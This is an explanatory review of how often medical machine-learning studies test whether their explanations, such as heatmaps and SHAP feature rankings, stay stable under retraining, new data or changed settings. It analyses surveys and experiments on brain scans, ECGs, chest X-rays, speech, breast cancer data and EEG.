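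The unfavourable results come from changes to preprocessing, settings and starting weights. In a study of 915 people, using a finer or coarser brain atlas changed which features were important for recognising autism. The researchers measured each feature's importance by shuffling its values among participants and recording how much the model's performance changed. The unfavourable results on starting weights come from the two retraining studies already mentioned, Thibeau-Sutre's and Eitel and Ritter's.

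On the effect of settings, Munroe and colleagues again rely on Thibeau-Sutre's study, but they draw a more negative conclusion than the original paper. They report that the explanations changed with the choice of regularisation weights, which control how strongly the method favours a small and smooth highlighted region. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues called the method stable because neighbouring values of these weights gave similar maps. Between the extreme values, which were a thousandfold apart, the similarity fell to 0.83 for one weight and 0.72 for the other. Both descriptions are accurate, but an analyst choosing between sensible values is choosing between neighbouring ones.

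Explanations stayed stable when the dataset changed but not when the random seed changed, partly because Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues changed the dataset without retraining. A new dataset should be the harder test, since it brings different patients and scanners and usually a new seed as well. The rest of the difference depends on how much agreement a study requires before it calls its explanations stable.

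### Is a correlation of 0.59 stable?

Munroe and colleagues give a number for only one comparison between datasets, which comes from *Generalizable, Reproducible, and Neuroscientifically Interpretable Imaging Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). Jin and colleagues trained a network to distinguish people with Alzheimer's from healthy people. The network included an attention module, which supplies the explanation. They used two unrelated databases, ADNI with 1,116 people and their own multi-centre collection with 716. For each database, they averaged the attention scores within each of 273 brain regions. The two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.59, which Jin and colleagues describe as strong reproducibility.

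A correlation of 0.59 means that one map accounts for about 35% of the variation in the other (0.59² ≈ 0.35). Jin and colleagues displayed the top 30% of regions in each map, or 82 of 273. If the scores in both maps roughly follow a bell curve, about 47 of the 82 regions displayed in one map (57%) would also be displayed in the other, compared with about 25 by chance.

The p-value is tiny, about 5 × 10⁻²⁷, but it is only evidence against a correlation of zero. With 273 regions, a correlation of just 0.12 would pass the usual 5% threshold. The p-value also overstates the evidence because the calculation treats the regions as independent, although neighbouring parts of the brain tend to have similar scores.

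Networks in the same study that were trained on one database classified people from the other with 86% to 87% accuracy, so the predictions transferred well even though the explanations agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.59. Jin and colleagues also compared the attention scores with the loss of grey matter in Alzheimer's patients, and found correlations of 0.30 in their own database and 0.22 in ADNI. The two attention maps therefore resembled each other more than either resembled the pattern of grey matter loss. Some of their agreement may come from factors unrelated to the disease, such as the networks' shared architecture and the general shape of the brain. A weight randomisation test could show how much.

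The correlation of 0.59 is also hard to interpret without a comparison between two networks trained on the same database. If their maps also correlated at about 0.6, the instability would come from training rather than from the change of dataset, whereas a correlation of 0.95 would mean that the dataset made a large difference. The 0.59 is not comparable with the 0.89 to 0.99 from Thibeau-Sutre's study either, because those are cosine similarities, which tend to be higher than Pearson correlations for such maps.

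With a value of 0.59, "partly reproducible" would be a fairer description than "stable". The value gives some support to a broad claim, such as that the networks in both databases relied heavily on the temporal lobe and the structures around the hippocampus. It is too low to support a list of individual regions as markers of disease, and it provides no information about single patients.

### One study out of 92

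An earlier survey gives a much lower figure. In *Interpretable machine learning for dementia* (2023), Martin, Townend and colleagues examined 92 studies and identified one (about 1%) that had assessed the robustness of its explanations.

Martin and colleagues searched PubMed, Scopus and Web of Science for work published before March 2022. They found 1,058 records, of which 530 were duplicates, read 144 papers in full and included 92. Their subject was narrower than that of Munroe and colleagues, because each study had to use machine learning to diagnose dementia or predict who would develop it. Their criteria were broader in other ways. They accepted preprints and simpler models such as decision trees, and 15 of the 92 studies used no imaging, only data such as speech or health records. The 1% therefore covers more than deep learning and brain scans.

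The one study they identified is the continuity test by Nigri and colleagues, which Munroe and colleagues did not list under robustness. It compared occlusion with a new method, the swap test. The swap test exchanges patches between the patient's scan and a reference scan from the other diagnostic group, instead of covering them, so the result still looks like a brain. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues explain in their 2022 survey that this is possible because software has already aligned the scans, which puts each brain region in roughly the same place.

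Nigri and colleagues measured the L2 distance between the heatmaps of similar images and compared it with a baseline of 30.6, the average distance between heatmaps of different images. In one of their networks, the distance was 16.9 for the swap test and 30.4 for occlusion, so a slight change to the image altered the occlusion heatmap about as much as switching to another scan. In a second network, occlusion did somewhat better, with a distance of 24.9, compared with 17.4 for the swap test. L2 distance depends on scale, so part of the swap test's advantage could reflect smaller scores, unless the heatmaps were on a common scale.

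Martin and colleagues also mention a "similar test" by Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues, the 2019 comparison of folds and settings. They do not make clear whether this study is one of the 92. If it is, the count rises to two, or 2%.

Even then, the figure is more of an observation than a systematic count. Martin and colleagues list what they extracted from every study, including the sample size, the explanation method, the important regions and any attempt to validate the explanations. Robustness is not a separate item on the list, and they mention the single study in their discussion of remaining challenges. They may have missed tests that studies mentioned in passing. Their discussion also leaves out Eitel and Ritter's paper, which dealt with Alzheimer's disease and had "robustness" in its title.

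The counts depend on how studies are classified, and the two surveys classify Jin's study differently. Martin and colleagues cite it among the studies that compared their explanations with a traditional statistical analysis of brain scans, and they do not mention its correlation between databases as a test of robustness. Munroe and colleagues include it in their robustness count. If the definition covered both continuity and changes of dataset, the dementia survey would contain at least two tests of robustness, or three with Thibeau-Sutre's study. That would be 2% or 3% of the 92 studies, still far below the 17% in the later survey.

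The two surveys largely agree on biological checks. Martin and colleagues found that 41 of 58 imaging studies relied on earlier research to judge qualitatively whether the model used regions affected by the disease. Seven studies included statistical tests designed for this purpose. Clinicians did not systematically validate the explanations in any of the 92 studies.

The two counts cannot be added together because at least eight studies appear in both surveys, including those by Nigri, Jin and Böhle and their colleagues. Thibeau-Sutre's would be a ninth if counted. Many of the studies in both surveys also used data from the same collection of volunteers, ADNI, which supplied scans or other records for 67 of the 92 dementia studies and about 30 of Munroe and colleagues' 75.

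## What have surveys of other medical data found?

Surveys of studies on speech, molecular data, health records, cancer scans and heart disease had findings similar to those for brain imaging, where 62 of 75 studies did not test the robustness of their explanations. However, their figures are harder to compare. Three surveys counted something close to a stability test and found it in 2% to 23% of studies. These results vary largely because each survey counted something different. Two larger surveys counted only whether researchers had evaluated their explanations in any way, so they don't show how many studies tested robustness.

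Shankar, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline*, counted stability tests in 13 studies that used speech recordings to detect Alzheimer's disease or milder cognitive decline. Pilodiya, Noori Hoshyar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery*, looked for stability tests in multi-omics models, which combine at least two kinds of molecular data, such as gene activity and chemical changes to DNA, to sort breast tumours into subtypes. Di Martino and Delmastro (2022), in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, surveyed 71 studies of patient records and of signals such as ECGs, and listed those that had checked the consistency of their explanations.

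*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) and *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2024) examine more broadly whether researchers had evaluated their explanations at all.

| Survey | Data | Years covered | Studies | What the survey counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
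| Shankar and colleagues | Speech | 2021–2025 | 13 | Stability of explanations across cross-validation folds | 3 (23%) |
| Pilodiya and colleagues | Molecular data from breast tumours | 2019–2026 | 59 | Any test of an explanation's stability, fidelity or robustness | 1 (2%) |
| Di Martino and Delmastro | Health records and signals | 2017–2021 | 71 | Agreement between explanations, mostly from different models or methods | 15 (21%) |
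| Fotopoulos and colleagues | Cancer scans | 2017–2024 | 371 | Any validation of explanations | 193 (52%) |
| Salih and colleagues | ECGs, records and scans of heart patients | Up to August 2023 | 213 | Any evaluation of explanations | 121 (57%) |

None of these rates is for deep learning alone. Only five of the 13 speech studies used it, compared with 260 of the 371 cancer studies (70%). Adding the rows together would count some studies twice. For example, a study of pulse signals appears in both Di Martino and Delmastro's survey and the one by Salih and colleagues.

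### Rankings instead of heatmaps

In most of the studies of speech, molecular data and health records, the explanation is a ranking of features. In a typical speech study, a volunteer describes a picture for one to three minutes, and software measures features such as the length of pauses and the range of vocabulary. A model uses these features to classify the speaker as healthy or in decline, and a method such as SHAP ranks the features by how much each contributed to the classification.

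Correlated features make such rankings less stable, because a new training run may swap two features that carry nearly the same information. Breast cancer data are an extreme case, because gene activity alone supplies tens of thousands of features and one of the studies had complete data for only 104 patients. Pilodiya and colleagues warn that explanations can vary between folds, or among correlated features, even when the model's performance stays the same.

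Salih and colleagues describe the normalised movement rate, a measure designed for this problem. The analyst removes the top-ranked feature, ranks the remaining ones again and records how far they have moved, then repeats the process with the new top feature. A value near 0 means the order hardly changes, and a value near 1 means correlations between the features have made the ranking unreliable. The measure is not in the survey's list of quantitative evaluations used in cardiology studies.

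A further complication in breast cancer studies is that the label the model predicts usually comes from the same data as its input. In 57 of the 59 prediction studies, the model predicted standard subtypes such as "luminal A". Laboratories can determine these subtypes with PAM50, a test that measures the activity of 50 genes. All 57 studies used gene activity as an input, and none reported removing those 50 genes first.

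A model of this kind can partly reconstruct the laboratory test. A ranking with the test's own genes at the top would be faithful to the model and biologically plausible, and it might also be very stable, since those genes define the answer. But it would add little to what the test's designers already knew about the tumours, so even passing a robustness check would not make it evidence of a new marker.

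Some of the breast cancer studies used artificial images. One method, OmicsFootPrint, arranges five kinds of molecular data in a circular picture so that an image network can process them, then uses SHAP to trace the important parts of the picture back to individual molecules. The designers chose where each molecule goes on the circle. Rearranging the molecules and retraining the network would be a natural robustness check, because the biology would stay the same. Pilodiya and colleagues write that the layout is a modelling assumption that needs stability checks.

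### Stability tests in speech and breast cancer studies

Shankar and colleagues found that five of the 13 speech studies had formally evaluated their explanations with technical measures. Three measured the stability of features across folds, two measured consistency and one measured faithfulness, so at least one study used more than one measure. "Consistency" might mean agreement between two explanation methods, in which case only the three stability studies tested robustness. The rate would be five of 13, or 38%, if the two consistency studies also tested robustness and were separate from those three.

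The rate may be even higher, because a table in the same survey lists some kind of stability analysis for six studies, including stability over time, between languages and under automatic transcription. Some of these analyses may concern the model or the features rather than the explanation, and it is unclear which three of the six Shankar and colleagues counted. The survey covers so few studies that each one changes the rate by almost eight percentage points.

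In the three studies that measured stability across folds, the correlations between importance scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.82, which Shankar and colleagues call moderate consistency. At 0.65, the scores from one fold account for about 42% of the variation in the scores from another. Models from different folds share most of their training data, so a larger change, such as a new group of patients, could well lower the correlation further.

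The most informative entry in the table is a study by Heitz and colleagues. They applied SHAP to a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, and measured the stability of each feature separately. Average word length and a measure of vocabulary range were among the most stable features. The Flesch-Kincaid score, an estimate of how difficult a text is to read, was the least stable. This is more useful than a single average because it shows which parts of the ranking are reliable. However, the study does not concern deep learning, since a random forest is not a neural network.

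Many of the speech studies analysed a written transcript, which can come from a person or from software. This allows another preprocessing check, with no direct equivalent in brain scans, of whether an explanation changes with the source of the transcript. In the three studies that reported the software's error rate, it was between 31% and 34%. An explanation that depends on vocabulary could change considerably if a clinic switches software.

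Heitz and colleagues compared the two kinds of transcript and found that the random forest's area under the ROC curve, a common measure of accuracy, fell from 0.888 to 0.865 with automatic transcripts (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). This comparison tests the robustness of the model but not of its explanations.

In the breast cancer survey, 22 of the 59 prediction studies used a post hoc method, usually SHAP, to find the most important molecular features. Pilodiya and colleagues found one study that had explicitly tested the stability, fidelity or robustness of its explanations. That is 2% of the 59 studies, or 5% of the 22 if it is one of them. Because the survey groups these three properties together, the study may have tested only fidelity, and the number that tested robustness could be zero.

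The true number could also be higher. Pilodiya and colleagues recorded a test only if the study reported it explicitly, and entered missing or vague information as "no/unclear". They acknowledge that this may miss tests that researchers ran but did not describe. One author extracted the data and a second checked every entry, but the second could see the first's answers, which made it easier to miss the same things. The survey also excluded conference papers and preprints, where machine-learning researchers publish much of their work.

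Researchers in this field do test the stability of results other than explanations. The same survey includes 11 studies that grouped similar tumours to look for new subtypes, and four of them (36%) tested whether the groups were stable. One repeatedly drew a random 80% of the patients and grouped them again. Another left out one kind of molecular data at a time and found that more than 85% of the assignments still agreed. Eleven studies are too few for a precise comparison, but the contrast with one in 59 is large. The same resampling would work for a ranking of genes.

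### When agreement counts as consistency

Most of the consistency checks that Di Martino and Delmastro found did not test robustness in the sense used here, because their survey defines consistency as agreement between explanations from several models or several explanation methods. The survey does not state a total, but its table of these checks contains 15 of the 71 studies, or 21%, far more than the breast cancer survey found.

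Eight of the 15 studies compared different types of model trained on the same data. One study of diabetes, for example, trained a random forest and another model made of decision trees, and applied SHAP to both. Frequent urination, excessive thirst and the patient's sex were the top three features in both models. Such agreement suggests that the finding does not depend on one type of model, but it does not show how much the explanation would vary if a model were retrained with a new random seed.

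Another five studies mainly compared explanation methods on a single model. Two of them predicted lung cancer survival from the same public dataset. In one, SHAP and LIME both ranked distant metastases first, but SHAP ranked spread to nearby lymph nodes second, while LIME ranked tumour behaviour second. As with heatmaps, this disagreement does not show that either ranking is unstable.

A study of drug side effects by Ward and colleagues compared both models and explanation methods, and also tested the methods by giving the models extra features made of random whole numbers. These features cannot help predict anything about new patients, so they should rank last. However, one method, which scores features by how well they split the data inside decision trees, ranked some of them as relevant. This method tends to favour features with many different values, a fault the researchers could have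 missed if they had only compared the methods with one another.

The last two of the 15 studies compared explanations between places or times. Song and colleagues predicted sudden kidney damage from hospital records. They trained a model at one site, tested it at six others and refitted it at each. Where performance dropped, the importance of the features also differed considerably. By this check with new data, the explanation was not robust, although the causes of kidney damage may actually differ between the hospitals' patients.

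Duckworth and colleagues trained a model on visits to a hospital's emergency department from before the COVID-19 pandemic, then tracked the average SHAP values from week to week. Shortness of breath and chest pain became more important when the virus began to spread. This change was useful because it indicated that the patients had changed and the model might need retraining. The study is not a test of robustness, even though the method looks similar, because explanations that stayed the same would not have revealed the change in patients.

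Di Martino and Delmastro list one of the clearest robustness tests in the survey under "quality assessment" rather than in the table of 15. For this test, Wickstrøm and colleagues independently trained a group of neural networks to detect heart attacks from heart signals and infections after surgery from repeated blood tests. For each moment in a recording, they measured how much the importance scores varied between the networks, and they kept only the moments that most of the networks agreed on. When they repeated the training with different starting weights, the group's combined explanation picked out mostly the same moments each time and was more consistent than a single network's.

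Another study under "quality assessment" reports a measure called stability, but uses the word in a different sense. The study explains predictions with if-then rules, and its stability score measures how often a rule is correct, with a penalty for rules that apply to very few patients. A survey that searched for "stability" would count this study and might miss the one by Wickstrøm and colleagues, which used "consistency".

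Going by the survey's descriptions, three of the 71 studies (4%) clearly changed something that should not matter and compared the resulting explanations. Two were by Song and colleagues and by Wickstrøm and colleagues. The third, on carers of patients with motor neurone disease, compared the top features across versions of a model trained on smaller and smaller sets of features. Only Wickstrøm and colleagues changed the starting weights of a neural network. The share of studies in this survey that tested robustness therefore ranges from 1% to 21%, depending on what counts as a test.

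The list of 15 may be incomplete even by the survey's own definition, because Di Martino and Delmastro restricted it to tables of features and to the studies they considered most relevant. They left out signals partly because heatmaps over a signal usually explain one prediction at a time, so a comparison would require looking at a very large number of them. They also caution that many of the explanation methods researchers compare are themselves sensitive to small changes in the input, so agreement between them cannot establish that a model is stable.

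### Surveys that counted any evaluation

The survey of cancer imaging, the largest of the five, found that 178 of 371 studies (48%) reported no validation of their explanations. Doctors or other users judged the explanations in 104 studies, 74 studies combined several approaches, ten used only quantitative measures, and eight compared the explanations with clinical or biological knowledge. These groups total 196, three more than the 193 studies with any validation, because some studies are in more than one group.

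None of the groups corresponds to robustness. The quantitative measures include the consistency of feature rankings, but Fotopoulos and colleagues note that most of the measures assess the model's predictions rather than its explanations. The area under the ROC curve, a typical example, does not depend on the heatmaps.

The group of studies that compared explanations with clinical knowledge also includes some that tested robustness by checking whether the important features stayed the same when the researchers divided the data differently. Robustness tests could therefore be among the quantitative, clinical or mixed studies, which together make up at most 92 of the 371 (25%). The number that tested robustness may be far smaller, but it could also be higher than 92, because the survey did not look specifically for these tests and may have missed some.

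The percentages in this survey are easy to misread because they have different bases. The table of results gives the 104 studies with expert judgement as 28% of all studies, but the 74 mixed studies as 38% of those with any validation. The mixed studies are 20% of all studies. The ten studies with only quantitative measures are 5% of those with any validation and 3% of all studies.

Fotopoulos and colleagues report validation in 72.2% of ultrasound studies and 76.9% of mammography studies, compared with 44.8% for CT and 43.1% for MRI. These percentages have a similar problem, because 72.2% of the survey's 63 ultrasound studies would be 45.5 studies, and the others don't give whole numbers either. They appear to come from a smaller subset. The difference between ultrasound and MRI is large enough that it may well be real, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

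In cardiology, Salih and colleagues found that 92 of 213 studies (43%) did not evaluate their explanations. In 79 studies (37%), researchers compared their explanations with earlier publications. In 23 (11%) they asked clinicians, and in 27 they used statistics or other quantitative measures. The survey also reports 11% for this last group, but 27 of 213 is 13%. Eight studies are in more than one group.

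The similar overall rates for cardiology (57%) and cancer imaging (52%) depend on how broadly each survey defined evaluation. The cardiology survey included studies that only cited earlier publications supporting their explanations. Without those studies, the cardiology figure falls to 47 studies, or 22%, counting once the three that both asked clinicians and used a quantitative measure. The comparable category in the cancer survey, clinical knowledge, contains only eight studies, so excluding them would change the rate little.

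Salih and colleagues describe each of the 27 quantitative evaluations in a line or two. Several tested fidelity by removing, hiding or shuffling the most important features and checking whether the model's performance dropped. One used a sanity check to test whether the explanation reflected the model or only the data, and another measured how similar the explanations from several methods were.

Only one of the 27 descriptions contains the word "stability", and it seems to refer to the model's performance on a different dataset, not to the robustness of its explanations. None mentions retraining the same model and comparing the explanations, but descriptions this short could have left out such a test, so the survey doesn't show that the rate is zero. The survey also predates the ECG study by Arends and colleagues, which compared ten training runs for each diagnosis.

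### Checks that explanations rarely fail

Most of the evaluations in these surveys test plausibility, and explanations rarely fail such tests. Of the 79 cardiology studies that compared their explanations with earlier publications, only one reported a contradiction. That study applied Grad-CAM to the ECGs of people with congenital long QT syndrome, an inherited heart rhythm disorder. The heatmaps highlighted the QRS complex, the tall spike in each heartbeat, which nobody had previously reported as important in this condition.

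Salih and colleagues point out that researchers can choose which publications to cite and may ignore those that disagree. Heart disease also has many known risk factors, so almost any ranking will include some of them. Two methods could produce quite different rankings for the same patients, and both would pass a check against the literature.

The explanations satisfied clinicians less often. Of the 23 cardiology studies that consulted clinicians, 11 found that the explanations fully matched their expectations, and 12 found only a partial match. But the quality of these evaluations varied. Four studies relied on a single expert, and only three reported how many years of experience their experts had. One of the more thorough studies asked 13 medical experts, with an average of about 16 years' experience, to assess SHAP rankings for patients with heart muscle disease.

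Expert approval cannot replace a robustness test, because a clinician normally sees only one explanation for each patient. In one of the speech studies, medical professionals gave the explanations good ratings, 3.96 out of 5 for interpretability and 3.85 for clinical relevance, but these ratings do not measure stability.

In 25 of the 59 breast cancer prediction studies, researchers checked whether the important genes belonged to known biological pathways or otherwise made biological sense. In two studies, they examined the selected biology in an outside data source. Across all of these fields, as in brain imaging, researchers checked whether an explanation made sense much more often than they checked whether they would get it again.

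Even a study that reviewers single out as a good example may not test robustness. Salih and colleagues recommend the approach of the pulse-signal study that also appears in Di Martino and Delmastro's survey. The study's researchers trained a network to recognise poor-quality recordings from a light sensor on the skin, and applied three explanation methods. They measured how much of the highlighted signal lay inside the sections experts had marked, and how much of the marked sections was highlighted. They also checked whether predictions were better when explanations matched the experts more closely, and found a weak to moderate correlation. The researchers evaluated plausibility carefully and used recordings from a different group of patients for testing, but neither survey mentions a comparison between training runs.

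### Different studies, the same patients

Shankar and colleagues write that the repeated appearance of certain signs of cognitive decline across studies supports the robustness of the explanation methods, though such agreement may not amount to a robustness test. Seven speech studies pointed to longer and more frequent pauses, slower speech and changes in the voice, and nine found similar patterns in language.

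Part of this agreement comes from shared data. Six of the 13 speech studies used recordings from the same public competition, and most of those six analysed the same 156 people. If these people differ in some way unrelated to dementia, every study that uses their recordings can find the same misleading feature. The overlap is greater in breast cancer, where 62 of the 70 studies used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumours. Pilodiya and colleagues could clearly identify only eight separate groups of patients in the whole survey.

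Agreement between studies of the same patients is still useful evidence. Different teams chose different models, settings and explanation methods, so a feature that keeps appearing is unlikely to depend on any one of those choices. This supports broad statements, such as that pauses help to identify dementia in these recordings, but not the ranking of features for an individual speaker. Shankar and colleagues report that LIME gave inconsistent explanations for similar patients, which is a failure of continuity. They conclude that researchers need standard tests of stability before they can call the methods robust.

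The dates of the surveys also limit what they can show about current practice. Di Martino and Delmastro's survey ends in 2021 and the cardiology survey in August 2023. More than half of the cancer imaging studies (200 of 371) date from 2024, the last year that survey covers. The breast cancer survey is the most recent, with studies up to September 2026, and it has the lowest rate in the table. The surveys differ in field and in what was counted, so this low rate does not show that testing has become rarer. But at least in breast cancer research, robustness tests are still uncommon despite the growing use of explanation methods.

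## What happens when explanations are tested?

Most medical studies leave out robustness checks, so the evidence about how robust explanations are comes mainly from papers written to test them. One of the largest is a 2026 ECG study by Arends and colleagues. Their networks were accurate for all nine diagnoses, but when the researchers retrained a network with a new random seed, most explanation methods gave maps that agreed only moderately with the earlier ones. Tests on brain scans, chest X-rays and molecular data have mostly had similar results, though some explanations were stable.

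### Four experiments on ECGs

Arends and colleagues used 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients at a university hospital in Utrecht. Software had condensed each ten-second recording into a median beat, a single representative heartbeat with less noise. They applied 12 explanation methods to the ten networks for each diagnosis, using ECGs from 250 patients held back for testing, and produced more than 1.5 million maps.

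The networks had a mean area under the ROC curve (AUROC) above 0.95 for every diagnosis. On a second measure that penalizes false alarms more heavily, they did clearly worse for sinus bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, perhaps because a single beat shows the heart rate only indirectly. But the maps behaved much the same for diagnoses with higher and lower scores.

In the first experiment, Arends and colleagues compared explanation methods on the same network and ECG. Two closely related methods had a correlation of 0.96, but correlations between different families of methods were low. Grad-CAM and related methods hardly agreed even with one another. Disagreement is not a failure, since the methods measure different things, but it means that the explanation a study publishes depends on the method it chose.

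In the second experiment, the retraining check, the mean correlation between maps from different seeds was between 0.41 and 0.65 for most methods, so one map accounted for roughly 17% to 42% of the variation in another. Guided GradCAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, had the lowest correlation, at 0.29. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of the input, had the highest, at 0.82. Results for plain Grad-CAM varied most (standard deviation 0.39), so some pairs of maps matched closely and others hardly at all.

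The correlations varied little by diagnosis, ranging from 0.54 to 0.62 when averaged over all methods. The correlation for recognising a normal rhythm was 0.57, although Arends and colleagues had expected more agreement on such simple tasks, where only a few parts of the heartbeat should matter.

The third experiment was the weight randomisation test, which they ran on a single network for atrial fibrillation to save computing time. All 12 methods passed the first part. Their maps changed within the first three steps of randomisation, about as fast as the network lost its accuracy. For most methods the correlation with the original map fell to nearly zero, but for SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and saliency (the plain gradient map) it stayed above zero even after all the weights had been randomised.

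The fourth experiment tested fidelity. Arends and colleagues took the 1% of data points that a method scored highest, replaced them with values estimated from neighbouring points plus a little random noise, and ran the network again. They repeated this 30 times, until they had altered 30% of the ECG. If a map highlights the data the network relies on, the AUROC should fall quickly.

With SmoothGrad's maps, the network's score fell to about 0.50, no better than guessing. It fell to about 0.65 for saliency and two other methods, and to about 0.75 for most of the rest. With Grad-CAM's maps it was still 0.92, so the network performed well without most of what Grad-CAM had highlighted. Grad-CAM is one of the most common methods in medical imaging, so this result matters beyond ECGs, although its maps may suit images better than one-dimensional signals.

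SmoothGrad's high agreement between seeds is therefore hard to explain by saying that its maps never change, although they still somewhat resembled the originals after randomisation. The added noise makes the fourth experiment less conclusive, because an ECG with many jagged points is unlike anything in the training data and may disrupt a network's predictions for that reason alone. Adding noise to the same number of randomly chosen points would show how much of the drop the noise itself causes.

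### Earlier tests on Alzheimer's scans

Two research groups ran retraining checks on Alzheimer's networks in 2019. Eitel and Ritter (2019), in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, used 969 scans from 344 people and trained the same network ten times. For each run, they averaged the heatmaps of all the patients the network had classified correctly. With guided backpropagation, only some of the ten average maps highlighted the hippocampus, and some gave a lot of weight to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

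Eitel and Ritter then listed the ten most important brain regions in each run and measured how many of those regions two runs shared. The result depended heavily on how they scored a region.

| Method | Total attribution in the region | Total divided by region size | Total in patients divided by total in healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 97% | 88% | 78% |
| Guided backpropagation | 97% | 81% | 69% |
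| Occlusion | 85% | 74% | 68% |
| Gradient × input | 73% | 69% | 46% |

The 97% in the first column is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because totals tend to be higher in large regions. The white matter and the cerebellum rank near the top partly because they contain so many voxels. The last column is the most relevant to a researcher looking for signs of disease, since a region that is equally bright in healthy people can't serve as a marker. It is also the noisiest, because healthy people's maps contain little attribution and dividing by small numbers magnifies chance differences.

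The ten networks also differed in accuracy, which may explain some of the variation between their maps. Their balanced accuracy, which gives patients and healthy people equal weight, ranged from 83% to 90%.

In the other 2019 study, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues restored grey matter in small regions of the scans, a method they had found stable on a fixed network. But the cosine similarity of the maps averaged 0.69 between networks trained from different starting weights and 0.65 between cross-validation folds. The similarity between two different patients' maps from a single network was 0.80.

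The maps had more in common than these averages suggest. In all five folds, the five most important regions included the hippocampus and the neighbouring parahippocampal gyrus on at least one side of the brain. The amygdala appeared in three folds, and the thalamus and three other regions each appeared in only one. A paper based on any one of the five networks could have correctly reported that the hippocampus mattered, but it might also have named the thalamus, which was not among the top five regions for the other four networks.

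### Chest X-rays

A year later, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) published the first broad test on X-rays, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They applied eight saliency-map methods to networks that detected pneumonia or a collapsed lung. They compared maps from two training runs using the structural similarity index, which is based on brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. They set the pass mark at 0.5, the midpoint of the scale. Two of the eight methods passed on collapsed lungs and four on pneumonia.

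XRAI was the most repeatable method in both cases, with similarities of 0.64 and 0.84. It scores whole regions of an image instead of single pixels. It was also one of the methods that failed the weight randomisation test on both datasets. Its maps from a fully randomised network resembled the originals more than maps of two different patients resembled each other. Part of XRAI's stability probably comes from the X-ray itself, since the region outlines depend on the image and not on the network.

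SmoothGrad, the most consistent method for ECGs, was the least repeatable of the eight here, with similarities of 0.18 and 0.27. Guided backpropagation, which did badly in the original randomisation tests on photographs, passed on both X-ray datasets. The two studies used different similarity measures, and Arun and colleagues compared only one pair of training runs per dataset, so both rankings are uncertain. Even so, researchers cannot choose a reliable method based on how well it did on another kind of data.

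Arun and colleagues also measured how well the maps located the disease. For comparison, they averaged all the boxes that marked pneumonia in the training and validation images and used this one average for every patient. The average located pneumonia better than seven of the eight methods, and only XRAI beat it.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, used a different measure of agreement on X-rays of patients with and without oedema (fluid in the lungs). They retrained a network with a new seed or a new order of training images, then trained a simple classifier to guess which of two networks an explanation came from. If the explanations are indistinguishable, the classifier is right half the time. The measure of consistency is

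C = 1 − 2 × |M − 0.5|,

where M is the classifier's accuracy, averaged over pairs of networks. It is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. Watson and colleagues report an average consistency of about 33%, which means the classifier recognised the source of an explanation about 83% of the time.

This is a very strict test. If one network always gives a single corner pixel a slightly higher score, the classifier can learn to recognise that network from the pixel, and consistency falls to zero even though the two heatmaps would look identical to a doctor. Watson and colleagues also measured M on the same explanations they had used to train the classifier, which tends to raise M. The 33% shows that retraining changes the explanations in a way a classifier can detect, but not that the heatmaps look different to a person.

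For comparison, they tested a support vector machine, an older kind of model, on images of handwritten digits and found a consistency of 94%. Training such a model has a single best solution, so there are no random starting weights to vary and the seed check is easy to pass. Training on a different sample of patients would be a fairer test of whether its explanations are reliable.

### Brain signals with a known answer

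Nobody knows exactly which parts of a real patient's recording a network ought to use. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) avoided this problem in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* by simulating EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They hid a known signal in artificial noise, so that the classes differed only in the signal's timing, frequency or location on the scalp. A correct explanation map had to highlight that difference.

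One study compared 12 explanation methods before and after randomising the network's weights or the training labels. It uses "robust" to mean that a method's maps change when the weights or labels are random, which this report calls a test of fidelity. DeepLift, which compares the network's response to an input with its response to a reference input, located the signal in time and frequency most accurately, and its maps changed after randomisation, as they should. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, did worst overall.

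Saliency located the signal fairly well in time and frequency, but it failed a basic test because its maps barely changed when the labels were random. The same researchers had searched the literature and found 33 EEG studies that explained a deep-learning model. Saliency was the most common method in those studies, and most of its users had probably never run this test.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

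Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared three network designs that sort chest X-rays into five classes, including tuberculosis and COVID-19. They made two maps of each image, one midway through training and one near the end, and measured how much the highlighted areas overlapped. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, so that changes in diagnosis would not affect the comparison.

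The maps come from two variants of Grad-CAM. In the table, overlap is the area highlighted in both maps divided by the area highlighted in either.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

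InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 has the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the method. A claim of stability also has to name the measure, a condition that their figures support but they do not stress. With both methods, ResNet50V2 is the least stable network by overlap but the most stable by correlation.

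The networks improved between the two stages, from an AUROC of about 0.97 to above 0.99, and a faithful map should change somewhat when a network learns something new. The comparison therefore did not test robustness alone. The reversal of the ranking is more informative than the size of any one figure.

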